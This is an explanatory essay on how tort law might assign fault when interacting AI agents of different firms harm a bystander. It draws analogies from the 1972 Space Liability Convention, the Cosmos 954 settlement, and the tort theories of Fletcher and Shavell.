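# Assigning fault when harm comes from interactions between autonomous AI systems

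## What does it mean to be at fault, and when is fault not needed?

Tort law is the part of the law, separate from criminal and contract law, that makes people pay for harm they cause to others. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes harm of a kind the law recognises. The usual remedy is money. In most cases the person who pays is at fault, meaning they caused the harm on purpose or through carelessness. In a smaller group of cases, the law makes people pay for harm they cause however careful they were.

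Choosing between requiring fault and not requiring it becomes difficult when two autonomous systems, run by different parties, react to each other and someone loses money or gets hurt. The Liability Convention of 1972, a space law treaty, uses both approaches. A State pays for damage on the ground without proof of fault, but pays for a collision in orbit only if someone shows fault. The treaty does not govern AI software, so it serves only as an analogy, and is useful only as far as the harms are alike.

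### Who stands behind an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying, messaging or changing files, with little step-by-step human direction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) likens older language models, which produce text on request, to copilots and likens agents to autopilots. OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, operated a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and could order groceries or book a flight. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (UK Competition and Markets Authority, 2026) gives processing refunds and managing marketing campaigns as examples of business uses.

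Courts do not collect damages from software, so a claim has to be brought against a person or firm behind it. The developer builds the model or the agent, and one firm may adapt what another has built. The operator deploys the agent. The user instructs it or deals with it directly, and is often the operator's employee, though a shopper who uses an agent to find cheap flights is both operator and user. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists further parties that tort law might reach, including providers of software tools, internet intermediaries, cloud companies and even chip makers.

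Blaming an AI system does little to protect its operator from liability. Under UK consumer law, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if a third party designed or supplied the agent, according to *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the regulator's guidance. A California statute goes further and bars defendants from raising an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. These rules stop operators from shifting blame to a system that cannot pay damages, but they do not establish whether the operator was careless.

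### A restocking agent, a delivery agent and a pharmacy

The following example and its figures are fictional. Firm A, a wholesaler, runs an agent that restocks its warehouse. Firm B, a haulier for A's suppliers, runs an agent that schedules deliveries. C, a pharmacy, runs neither agent but buys from the same suppliers and gets its deliveries from the same vans. The three have no contracts with one another.

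A's agent has instructions to keep the shelves full, so when a delivery date slips, it orders more to cover the gap. B's agent has instructions to fill its vans cheaply, so when orders grow, it regroups the loads and delays some deliveries. One night A's agent adds 100 cases to an order, and B's agent delays the delivery. A's agent sees the new date and orders another 120 cases, and B's agent delays deliveries again.

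If every new order is 1.2 times the one before, the twentieth reaction is an order for about 3,800 cases. If the multiplier had been 0.8, the extra orders would have died away the same night. The multiplier depends on both agents' settings, so neither firm could have calculated it from its own agent's settings alone.

By morning A has lost $60,000 on stock it cannot sell, and B has lost $40,000 on vans and storage. C's medicines are stuck behind the backlog, which costs it $200,000 in sales. Each agent worked as specified. This is an interaction harm, which arises from what two or more autonomous systems do in response to each other and which none of them would have caused alone. C is a bystander because it was harmed but ran none of the systems involved.

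### What a negligence claim needs

Nobody in the example meant any harm, so a claim based on fault would be a claim in negligence. Negligence means failing to take the care that the law requires and thereby harming someone entitled to that care. Courts have divided negligence into between two and five elements, according to the UBC Wiki, a Canadian teaching resource. The usual version has four: duty, breach, causation and damage. All four are present when a driver reading a text message hits and injures a cyclist.

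The driver owes other people on the road a duty of care, even without a contract. Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe it as a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, which everyone owes to anyone they foreseeably put at risk.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of precaution a court uses to judge whether conduct was careless. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a jury instruction, sets that standard as what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. A driver who reads a text at the wheel clearly falls below it. Doctors are held to a stricter standard, the prevailing practice of their profession. It is much less settled what standard should apply to a firm that leaves an AI agent running overnight.

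Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. The last element is damage, which here is the cyclist's broken leg. Without damage, the driver may still have committed a traffic offence, but the cyclist has nothing to sue for.

C's claim against A runs into trouble at several of these points. The spiral would not have happened without both A's agent and B's, but C must show that a breach caused the harm, and owning an agent is not a breach. C has to identify something A should have done differently, such as capping the size of overnight orders, and show that a cap would have stopped the spiral in time. A will reply that its agent did exactly what its specification required. A firm can be careless in what it specifies, but C must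 prove that carelessness. A can also argue that it could not have foreseen the losses of a pharmacy it had never dealt with.

C's claim may fail on the duty element before a court reaches these arguments. C lost only money, with no injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts have long been reluctant to award damages for it when the defendant was merely careless. For example, a trucker who carelessly wrecks a bridge normally doesn't owe the shop on the far side for its lost customers. Chief Justice Hecht (2014), writing for the Texas Supreme Court, gave two reasons for this limit: foreseeability alone is too vague a boundary on liability, and parties can handle some economic risks better by contract. The second reason is weaker for C, which had no contract with A or B and no particular reason to seek one.

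C's position would be different if it had already owned a load of refrigerated vaccines that spoiled in a van trapped by the backlog. That would be property damage, which the general duty covers, even though the conduct of A and B and the sum lost would be the same. The limit would also affect A and B if they sued each other, because their losses are purely financial too.

Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole". In his example, a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a consumer, and existing negligence law gives the consumer no claim against anyone. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person had done them. This duty would cover the fraudulent sales agent but not C, because ordering stock and moving a delivery date are lawful, however often they are repeated.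 His alternative, a duty based on what consumers and third parties may legitimately expect of a safe model, might cover C, but someone would first have to decide what a pharmacy may expect of a stranger's restocking software.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm they caused, no matter how careful they were. If a man's tiger escapes from a sound cage and mauls a neighbour, the man must pay. The neighbour still has to prove the injury and its cause, but not that the man was careless.

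American courts apply strict liability to certain abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. They consider the size of the risk, how far reasonable care could reduce it, how common the activity is, and its social value. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think that developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but note that courts seldom add to the list. Restocking software would be unlikely to qualify, because it is useful, many firms use it, and a simple cap on orders makes it much safer.

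Product liability is a more likely route. If a phone charger explodes in someone's kitchen, the injured person can recover damages from the seller by proving that the charger was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without showing that anyone at the factory was careless. One reason for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure the loss more easily than the customer can. The rule is less strict than its reputation suggests. Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe it as a mixture of standards, some close to negligence, that varies between American states.

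The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because people's expectations count, an agent can match its specification perfectly and still be defective. Courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection. This seems close to the case of A and B, but it may not apply, since nobody chose to use these two agents together. They met because both firms worked with the same suppliers.

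The directive lists software as a product, which settles a long-running argument. It also treats as a manufacturer any firm that develops an agent, sells one under its own name or builds one for its own use. C still gets nothing from it, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of non-professional data. Financial losses count only when they follow from one of these kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this gap with JPMorgan Chase's October 2026 warning that customers who give an AI agent their log-in details will bear the resulting losses themselves.

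The EU withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that might have filled some of the gaps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. Members of the European Parliament were divided over the idea in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member made the exploding charger comparison during that dispute.

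In the United States, it is still unclear whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved the question, which leaves ordinary negligence as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. In May 2025, however, a federal trial court in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against the maker of a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the ruling "a complete game-changer", which seems too strong for one court's early decision in a case that the parties later agreed to settle. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would declare AI systems to be products and set separate rules for developers and deployers, who are roughly the firms called operators here. Its headings refer to harm to businesses as well as consumers, so it might cover harm to a firm like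 C.

Scholars disagree about how much of this needs fixing. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general legal principles, including tort, can handle AI as they handled earlier technologies, and that special statutes become outdated and favour incumbents. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would match the rule to the harm, applying negligence to some uses of AI and product liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. The example of A, B and C gives some support to Abraham and Sharkey, because general law can resolve the pharmacy's case but may well leave the pharmacy to bear the whole $200,000.

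### Who owes C, and what A and B owe each other

Suppose C overcomes these obstacles and wins against both firms. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. If two careless drivers collide and one of the cars goes through a shop window, the shopkeeper can recover the full cost of the damage from either driver. Similarly, C could collect the full $200,000 from A and leave A to recover a share from B. If the court found the two equally responsible, that share would be $100,000. If B had gone bankrupt, A would be left with the whole sum. The rule thus shifts the risk of a defendant's insolvency from the victim to the other defendant.

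Even under joint and several liability, C must prove a case against each firm it wants to hold liable. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Joint and Several Liability* explains that a court first decides who is liable and only then turns to apportionment, the division of the loss among the parties who contributed to it. If C can prove its case only against A, B owes no share in that action.

The order of these steps separates the question of who owes C from the question of what A and B owe each other. C, the pharmacy, ran no agent, gained nothing from either one and could not have switched them off. A and B, by contrast, each put an autonomous system to work for their own benefit, helped to create the danger and then suffered from it. A legal system can answer the two questions differently. It could make A and B pay C without proof of fault, and still require each of them to prove the other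 careless before recovering any of its own loss.

With no liability, A bears $60,000 of the $300,000 loss, B bears $40,000 and C bears $200,000. If A and B must compensate C in equal shares but can prove nothing against each other, A loses $160,000 in total, B loses $140,000 and C loses nothing.

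## How does space law divide liability between the ground and orbit?

If A, B and C were States, and satellites belonging to A and B collided and dropped wreckage on C, C could recover all its losses under the Liability Convention. A and B would bear their own losses unless one proved the other at fault. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention in November 1971, and it came into force in September 1972. The United Nations (2008) reprints it in a collection of space treaties. The Convention's first seven articles mostly set out who owes compensation to whom, and much of the rest covers procedure.

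### Why States pay rather than companies

A company that owns a satellite owes nothing under the Convention, because the duty to pay belongs to States. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already made each State responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private firms, and required it to authorise and supervise them. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, traces this to a Cold War compromise. The United States wanted private firms to be free to use space and the Soviet Union wanted to ban them, so they agreed to allow private activity but make States responsible for it.

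The Convention has no specific rule for private launches, which became common only later. Most fall under it anyway, because a State is liable for rockets launched from its territory, no matter who owns them. It is less clear whether the Convention covers a private launch from a ship on the high seas. Some scholars think it does not, but the prevailing view, according to Pedrazzi, attributes the launch to the firm's home State.

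Governments can require satellite operators to reimburse them for compensation they pay to foreign victims. Teige (2026) reports in *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* that Estonia's cabinet backed a bill on 26 November 2026 under which an operator could have to repay the State the full amount, even if the operator was not at fault. Operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident and could have to pay anything above that themselves. The operator may therefore pay in the end, but that depends on national law, and foreign victims do not have to seek compensation from the operator.

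### Damage and the launching State

Article I defines damage as loss of life, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. The definition does not mention purely financial loss. If wreckage blocked the only road to a pharmacy without touching the building, the pharmacy's lost sales would probably not count, and they might not count in negligence either.

The law is less clear on financial loss that follows from physical damage. McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* treats such indirect losses as unsettled but arguably covered, since the Convention aims to restore victims to the position they were in before the damage. Pedrazzi thinks the drafters mainly had in mind physical damage from an impact, or contamination after one. He leaves open whether harm by other means, such as radio emissions, would qualify.

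A space object includes its component parts and the rocket that carried it, and most commentators include debris. Liability for a space object falls on the launching State. A State is a launching State if it launches the object, procures the launch, or if its territory or facility is used for the launch. If a government pays a foreign launch service to put up its satellite from a third country, all three States are launching States.

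Article V makes States that launch an object together jointly and severally liable for any damage it causes, even if they have agreed how to share the cost. The definition of "launching State" does not provide for that status to end when the satellite stops working or a foreign company buys it.

### Absolute liability below, fault above

Article II makes a launching State "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. If a spent rocket stage falls through a school roof, the claimant has to show only that the stage caused the damage and which State launched it.

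Absolute liability is strict liability with very few defences. Article VI allows one, for cases where the claimant State, or someone it represents, contributed to the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, but not through ordinary carelessness. The launching State has to prove this, and the defence reduces the payment only to the extent that the claimant's conduct contributed. A launching State whose activities broke international law cannot use the defence. There is also no exception for interference by outsiders, so on a plain reading a State would have to pay even if hackers had seized its satellite and steered it into a city.

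Article III applies when one State's space object damages another State's space object, or people or property on board, anywhere other than on the Earth's surface. The launching State is liable only if the damage was due to its own fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible. The Convention does not define fault, and Pedrazzi says the lack of clear standards of diligence in space makes the rule particularly hard to apply.

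Which rule applies depends on what is damaged as well as on altitude. If a State's space object hits an airliner at 11,000 metres, that State is absolutely liable, but if it hits another State's rocket climbing through the same air, the claimant must prove fault. Absolute liability also applies if another State's debris hits a satellite still in its factory, because the damage happens on the ground. On a literal reading, neither Article II nor Article III protects an astronaut on a spacewalk, because the astronaut is not on board anything.

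### When two satellites collide and a third State suffers

Article IV covers the situation closest to the pharmacy's, in which space objects of two launching States collide away from the Earth's surface and the collision harms a third State or its people. The first two States are jointly and severally liable to the third, but what the third must prove depends on where the harm occurred.

Suppose two satellites collide. State A loses one worth $60 million, State B loses one worth $40 million, and the wreckage does $200 million of damage to a port in State C. Because the port is on the ground, liability to C is absolute, and C can collect the full $200 million from either A or B without showing that either was careless.

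If the wreckage had instead destroyed C's satellite in orbit, C would have to prove fault. Article IV bases this liability on the fault of "either" of the first two States. That could mean C has to prove only one of them at fault to hold both liable, although a State found blameless would surely resist that reading.

After C has been compensated, A and B divide the cost according to how far each was at fault. If nobody can establish the extent of their fault, they split the cost equally, so each would bear $100 million of the damage to the port. The equal split keeps the State that C happened to pursue from bearing the whole cost when fault is unclear.

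The equal split applies only to what A and B owe C. Their claims against each other for the lost satellites fall under Article III, which has no such default. If neither can prove fault, A loses $160 million and B loses $140 million. If B can prove that A alone was at fault, A bears the entire $300 million. That proof would therefore save B $140 million, but it wouldn't change what C receives.

### Who can claim, and how

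Under Article VII, the Convention does not apply to a launching State's own nationals, to foreigners while they are taking part in operating the space object, or to foreigners whom the launching State has invited to the immediate vicinity of a planned launch or recovery area. It still covers other foreigners, such as a fisherman in another country's waters.

People hurt by their own State's space objects have to rely on domestic law. In 2024, discarded equipment from the International Space Station hit the Oteros' house in Florida. The family's lawyers asked NASA to accept strict liability in line with US international commitments, and argued negligence as a fallback. *A Defense Attorneys Guide to the Galaxy* (2025) reports that NASA paid the family and their insurer $44,151.22 to settle, and calls the case the first space debris claim in US history.

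A foreign victim's State of nationality can present a claim under the Convention to the launching State through diplomatic channels, but the victim cannot. If the State of nationality does not claim, the State where the damage happened may do so, and if neither does, the State where the victim permanently lives may. The claim must be presented within one year of the damage or of the identification of the liable State, with some extra time for a State that could not reasonably have known the facts. A victim may sue in the launching State's courts instead, but no State can bring a Convention claim for the same damage while that case is under way.

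Under Article XII, compensation must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage. The Convention sets no upper limit on the amount.

If the two sides have not settled a year after the claimant submits its documents, either can demand a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member, and the two sides choose a chairman together. If they cannot agree on one within four months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. A State cannot block the process by refusing to appoint its member, because the chairman can then decide the case alone.

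The Commission's decision binds the parties only if they have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The Commission must publish its decision and the reasons for it, so a State that refused to pay would do so in public. McGill University describes the risk to a State's reputation as the Convention's only means of enforcement, and Pedrazzi calls the settlement procedure the Convention's main flaw.

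The procedure is also slow. A State that used all the time allowed at each stage could wait about three and a half years from the accident to the decision, even without an extension.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that day that the reactor was designed to be destroyed completely on re-entry and that any pollution would be insignificant. However, all but two of the fragments that search teams recovered were radioactive, some of them lethally so, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

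The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost Canada almost C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that the claim covered only the extra costs, leaving out personnel and equipment that Canada would have paid for anyway. Canada also left out American help with the search, which cost an estimated US$3 million, and asked for no interest on its own costs. It presented the claim on 23 January 1979, just inside the one-year limit.

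Identifying the launching State was easy. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet representatives acknowledged that the debris came from their satellite. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor, but Article II did not require Canada to prove that anyone had been careless.

The harder question was whether the debris had caused damage as the Convention defines it. It had injured nobody and destroyed no buildings. Canada argued that radioactive material had made part of its territory unfit for use, which amounted to property damage, and that it had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up. It also relied on general international law, claiming among other things that the satellite's entry alone had violated its sovereignty. Schwartz and Berlin consider the sovereignty claim extremely weak and incompatible with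 the Convention.

Talks began only in 1980. On 2 April 1981 the two governments signed a protocol under which the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, just under half the claim and about a fifth of what Canada had spent. The protocol describes the payment as a "full and final settlement" and mentions neither liability nor the Convention. The Soviet Union never expressly accepted liability, and the parties never went to a Claims Commission.

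The settlement thus left open whether clean-up costs count as damage, and whether Canada could rely on general international law alongside the Convention. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space that include properly documented search, recovery and clean-up costs in compensation. Pedrazzi thinks this resolved the question of clean-up costs, though the principles are not formally binding and concern nuclear-powered objects. The case could not clarify what fault means in orbit, because the damage was on the ground.

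The C$3 million payment is weak evidence that absolute liability helps a claimant in negotiations, even against an unfriendly government. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of the payment was due to the Convention and how much to diplomacy.

### Has anyone claimed since?

The crash of Cosmos 954 led to the only known claim by one State against another for damage caused by a space object, according to McGill University's commentary, written 47 years later. The 2009 collision between an American and a Russian satellite did not lead to a formal claim under the Convention.

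The closest recent candidate comes from Kenya. The Kenya Space Agency confirmed that a metal ring about 2.5 metres across and weighing some 500 kg landed in Mukuku village on 30 December 2024. Nation.Africa's *Rocket debris* reported that Kenya had notified India of a demand for compensation. Months later, officials established that the ring came from a French rocket that had launched an American broadcasting satellite, according to 朝日新聞GLOBE＋'s *頭上から落ちてくる巨大な「宇宙ごみ」* (2026), a Japanese translation of a New York Times report. The ring had been in orbit for more than 16 years. It is unclear whether Kenya has since presented a formal claim to France.

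Uganda faced a different problem after debris, probably from the American company SpaceX, damaged property there in 2023. It had not joined the Liability Convention, so it would have to rely on the Outer Space Treaty, general international law or American courts. eNCA's *Mexico president threatens to sue over SpaceX rocket debris* reports that in June 2025 Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, threatened lawsuits over debris and contamination from SpaceX's Texas site. A rocket had exploded there during a ground test. The Convention covers attempted launches, but it is debatable whether a ground test counts as an attempted launch. No resulting claim under the Convention is publicly known.

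Identifying the launching State may become harder. Gohd (2026) wrote in December that Russia had told the UN it would no longer report its military satellites, and described the decision as a breach of a 50-year-old agreement. Cosmos 954 was a military satellite, and Canada's claim cited the official notice of its launch to the UN. Without such notices, a victim may struggle to identify which State to claim against, even where it need not prove fault.

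| Place of damage | Victim | Rule | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, or to an aircraft in flight | Another State or its people | Absolute liability (Article II) | Damage, its cause and the launching State |
| Away from the Earth's surface | Another State's space object, or people or property on board | Fault (Article III) | The same, plus fault |
| On the ground, or to an aircraft in flight, after two States' objects collide in space | A third State or its people | Absolute, joint and several liability (Article IV) | Damage, its cause in the collision and the launching State pursued |
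| Away from the Earth's surface, after two other States' objects collide | A third State's space object, or people or property on board | Joint and several liability based on fault (Article IV) | The same, plus the fault of either colliding State |
| Anywhere | The launching State's own nationals | The Convention does not apply (Article VII) | Whatever domestic law requires |

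## Why treat bystanders and fellow operators differently?

The diplomats who negotiated the Liability Convention gave several reasons why an operator harmed in orbit should have to prove another operator's fault, while a victim on the ground should not. Legal theorists and economists have offered other reasons, which apply well beyond space.

### What the negotiators argued

A legal sub-committee of the UN's space committee first discussed liability in 1962. By 1968 it was working from five rival drafts from the United States, Hungary, Belgium, Italy and India. *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft* (Hailbronner, 1970) reports that delegates broadly agreed that absolute liability should be the starting point. Many of them argued for it because space activities were especially dangerous and victims would struggle to prove negligence.

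The French delegate also argued that justice required favouring the third State, "whose role had been purely passive", because it had no part in the launch and no influence over it, while the launching State benefited. *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1973) quotes this argument from the UN's records. Iran's delegate opposed a cap on compensation because it could make launching States less careful.

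Collisions between space objects were harder to settle. The first American draft left them out, so that each side would bear its own costs. A later American draft applied absolute liability everywhere, including to these collisions. Mexico's delegate objected that this could produce absurd results if a small, cheap object collided with an advanced one, such as a space laboratory. Suppose a collision destroys a $1 million object and a $500 million laboratory. Under mutual absolute liability, the owner of the cheaper object would pay $500 million and receive $1 million, even if the laboratory's crew had caused the crash.

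Italy proposed a compromise in which the law would presume both sides at fault unless they proved otherwise, but that also failed. *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* points out that evidence from orbit would be so scarce that few States could rebut the presumption, so the result would usually be the same as under absolute liability. In 1968 the United States gave up its position and submitted a text requiring fault, which drew on Hungarian and Japanese proposals.

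Hailbronner explains the division by arguing that people on the ground cannot protect themselves against falling spacecraft, while those who take part in space activities know the risks and the law can presume that they accept them. A 1961 draft treaty on aerial collisions made the same division, with fault-based liability between aircraft and absolute liability to people below.

The difficulty of proving negligence supports absolute liability at least as strongly in orbit as on the ground, so it cannot justify treating the two differently. The justification has to come from the passivity of people on the ground and the operators' acceptance of risk. Acceptance of risk also helps to explain why the final text requires fault instead of ruling out claims between operators altogether. A State that launches a satellite may accept the risk of collisions without accepting carelessness by other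 States.

C, the pharmacy in the earlier example, was as passive as the people on the ground. It is less clear that A, the wholesaler, and B, the haulier, accepted the risk of a spiral. Launching States know they share orbits with other satellites, but A may not have known that B's scheduling agent existed, let alone that it would react to A's orders.

### One-sided and reciprocal risk

Two months after the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention, *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) made a general argument for much the same division. Fletcher held that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk. Someone who imposes a risk on others that is greater than, and different from, the risks those others impose in return should compensate them for any injury it causes. When people impose about the same risk on each other (reciprocal risk), each should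 bear their own losses unless someone imposes more than the usual level of risk.

His example is aviation. Aircraft endanger the people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger aircraft, so strict liability is fair. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot should be liable for a mid-air collision only if the pilot flew negligently. On this view, negligence is a kind of one-sided risk, because a careless pilot endangers careful ones more than they endanger the careless pilot.

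Fletcher applied the same test to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts made the reservoir's owner pay, although the careless parties were independent contractors. Fletcher (who has no connection with the case) thought the result was right because a reservoir was an unusual danger in mining country. In a textile district full of dams and reservoirs, neighbours would have exposed each other to the risk of flooding, and strict liability would only have replaced each owner's risk of losing property with the risk of paying for a neighbour's loss.

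On this argument, C has a stronger claim than A or B because it exposed neither firm to a danger comparable to the one their agents created for it. A and B created risks of about the same size for each other, since the spiral cost one $60,000 and the other $40,000. Even if both had carelessly left out a limit on their agents, Fletcher would still treat the risk as reciprocal and leave each firm with its own loss.

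However, his theory protects bystanders less than the Convention does, because it excuses people who could not have known of the danger. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother minks on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have anticipated the minks' reaction. A could make a similar argument against C, but a launching State could not use it to avoid paying for damage on the ground.

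In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Hurd (2003) argues that Fletcher's theory of reciprocal risk is incoherent. To decide whether two risks are reciprocal, a judge must decide what kinds of risk they are, and Hurd sees no principled way to do that. The judge could compare the chances of a rottweiler bite, a dog bite, an animal bite or any physical harm. If one neighbour keeps an ocelot, which pounces from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement, the judge could even class both as "risks from above".

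The same difficulty arises with software. The risks from A's and B's agents are reciprocal if the category is disruption to deliveries, but not if it is excessive ordering, which only A's agent can do. This is a serious problem for a judge classifying risks case by case. The Convention largely avoids it by fixing the categories in advance, according to where the damage happens and what is damaged. A statute on AI agents could do something similar, though someone would still have to choose the categories.

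Hurd also argues that Fletcher's theory makes actual harm incidental. If the wrong lies in exposing people to more than their share of risk, the ocelot's owner commits it by bringing the animal home, not when it mauls a child. The owner should then pay for the risk even if the animal never hurts anyone, which would be closer to a tax than to tort law. This is a strong objection to reciprocity as a theory of all tort liability, but a weaker one if lawmakers use reciprocity only to choose between strict liability and negligence, since both already require damage.

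### Who can take care, and how much they do

Fletcher did not want courts to decide cases by what would most benefit society, but economists who study accidents start from that question. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) judged each rule by the total benefit people get from their activities, minus the cost of accidents and of preventing them. That total depends on how carefully people act and how much they engage in the activity.

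Strict liability is a better rule than negligence when only the injurer can prevent the accident, as when a plane crashes into a house. Under strict liability, the airline pays for every such crash, so it has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It will also fly only when a flight is worth more than its full cost, including the expected damage to houses. Under negligence, the airline will take due care to avoid liability, but it pays nothing for the crashes that happen anyway. It has no reason to count them when deciding how many flights to run, so it runs too many.

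The choice between strict liability and negligence is harder when both sides can affect the risk, as drivers and pedestrians can. A pedestrian who could always recover full damages would have less reason to look before crossing, so strict liability needs a defence for cases where the victim was careless. With that defence, drivers take care and drive the right amount. Pedestrians also take care, but they walk too much because drivers pay for the accidents that remain. Under negligence, pedestrians bear the losses from those accidents, so drivers drive too much. Shavell calls this a choice of "the lesser of two evils", which depends on whether it matters more to reduce driving or walking.

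He also proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity, but damages only move the loss from one side to the other.

This supports absolute liability for damage on the ground. The Convention's narrow defence gives victims little reason to take ordinary care, but that hardly matters if they can do nothing useful to protect themselves. The pharmacy can do more than a villager under a falling rocket stage. Suppose C could have avoided $50,000 of its lost sales by keeping reserve stock that cost $5,000. If A and B had to cover all its losses, C would have no financial reason to buy the stock. A strict rule for bystanders to AI agents might therefore need a defence based on the victim's ordinary carelessness, which the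 Convention lacks.

### Two vehicles that each lose $25,000

Unlike a driver and a pedestrian, A and B are each both injurer and victim. Shavell (2019) modelled accidents of this kind in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*. The travellers in his model are passengers, so no driver can be at fault. They choose how safe a vehicle to buy and how far to travel.

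Suppose Ann and Ben each own an autonomous vehicle, and each loses $25,000 whenever the two collide. The cost to society is $50,000 per accident. The number of accidents to expect in a year is

k × (Ann's miles) × (Ben's miles) × q

where k reflects how often their routes cross, and q is the chance of a crash each time the vehicles meet. Because the formula multiplies the two distances, accidents quadruple if both people double their travel. A safer vehicle lowers q for both of them.

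In Shavell's example, Ann travels 10,000 miles a year and Ben 15,000, and their vehicles meet 50 times. If Ann's vehicle costs $30,000, the chance of a crash at each meeting is 0.3%, or 0.15 expected accidents a year. A $31,000 vehicle would lower the chance to 0.25%, preventing 0.025 accidents a year and saving society $1,250, which is more than the extra $1,000. But it would reduce Ann's own expected losses by only $625, so she buys the cheaper vehicle. She also travels too much. With the cheaper vehicle, another 1,000 miles would add $750 to society's expected losses but only $375 to hers, so she will make the trips even if they are worth just $400 to her.

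Making Ann and Ben strictly liable to each other doesn't change what either loses in a collision. Each pays the other $25,000, so the payments cancel and each still bears $25,000, as they would with no liability.

Strict liability for the makers, which many legal scholars recommend, produces the same outcome in the model. The maker of Ann's vehicle would pay Ben $25,000 per accident and recover the money by charging Ann a per-mile fee. The maker of Ben's vehicle would compensate Ann for her own loss. Ann would therefore still face a cost of $25,000 per accident, through the fee. Liability would not make the makers build safer vehicles, because buyers who bear their own losses already demand safety, and the makers' liability only replaces that demand with an equally strong incentive.

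Shavell proposes that Ann and Ben should instead pay damages to the state. Ann would bear her own $25,000 loss and pay the state another $25,000 for Ben's, and Ben would do the same. Each would then face the full $50,000 and have reason to buy the safer vehicle and make only worthwhile trips. Together they would bear $100,000 for an accident that cost $50,000. In the model, this does not make them too cautious, because they are strangers who decide separately, but it would if they decided jointly.

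Fault liability for makers gets one of the two choices right. Suppose a maker must pay for harm to the other vehicle only if its own vehicle falls below the best level of safety, here the $31,000 model. If Ann bought the $30,000 vehicle, its maker would be liable and would charge her $3,750 a year in fees. She would also expect $3,750 in losses of her own, for a total of $7,500 on top of the $30,000. With the safer vehicle, she would pay $1,000 more for the vehicle, expect $3,125 in losses and owe no fee, for a total of $4,125. She therefore buys the safer one.

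But once every vehicle meets the standard, no maker is at fault and nobody pays for anyone else's losses. Another 1,000 miles then costs Ann $312.50 and society $625, so she travels too much in a safe vehicle. (In the formal version of the model the excess is not certain, because the required level of safety rises with mileage, and that can discourage travel.)

The fault rule also relies on courts knowing the best level of safety. Shavell doubts they could set the right standard for matters such as communication between vehicles or whether sensors should detect black ice. A maker that pays for all the harm has reason to look for improvements that no court would think of.

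### What the model implies for A and B

In the restocking example, A lost $60,000 and B lost $40,000, so the two operators' joint loss was $100,000. With no liability, each bears its own loss. With mutual strict liability, A pays B $40,000 and receives $60,000, so A ends up bearing $40,000 and B $60,000. Because their losses differ, swapping them changes which operator has more reason to be careful, but neither faces the full $100,000. If damages go to the state instead, both operators face the full amount, because each bears its own loss and also pays for the other's.

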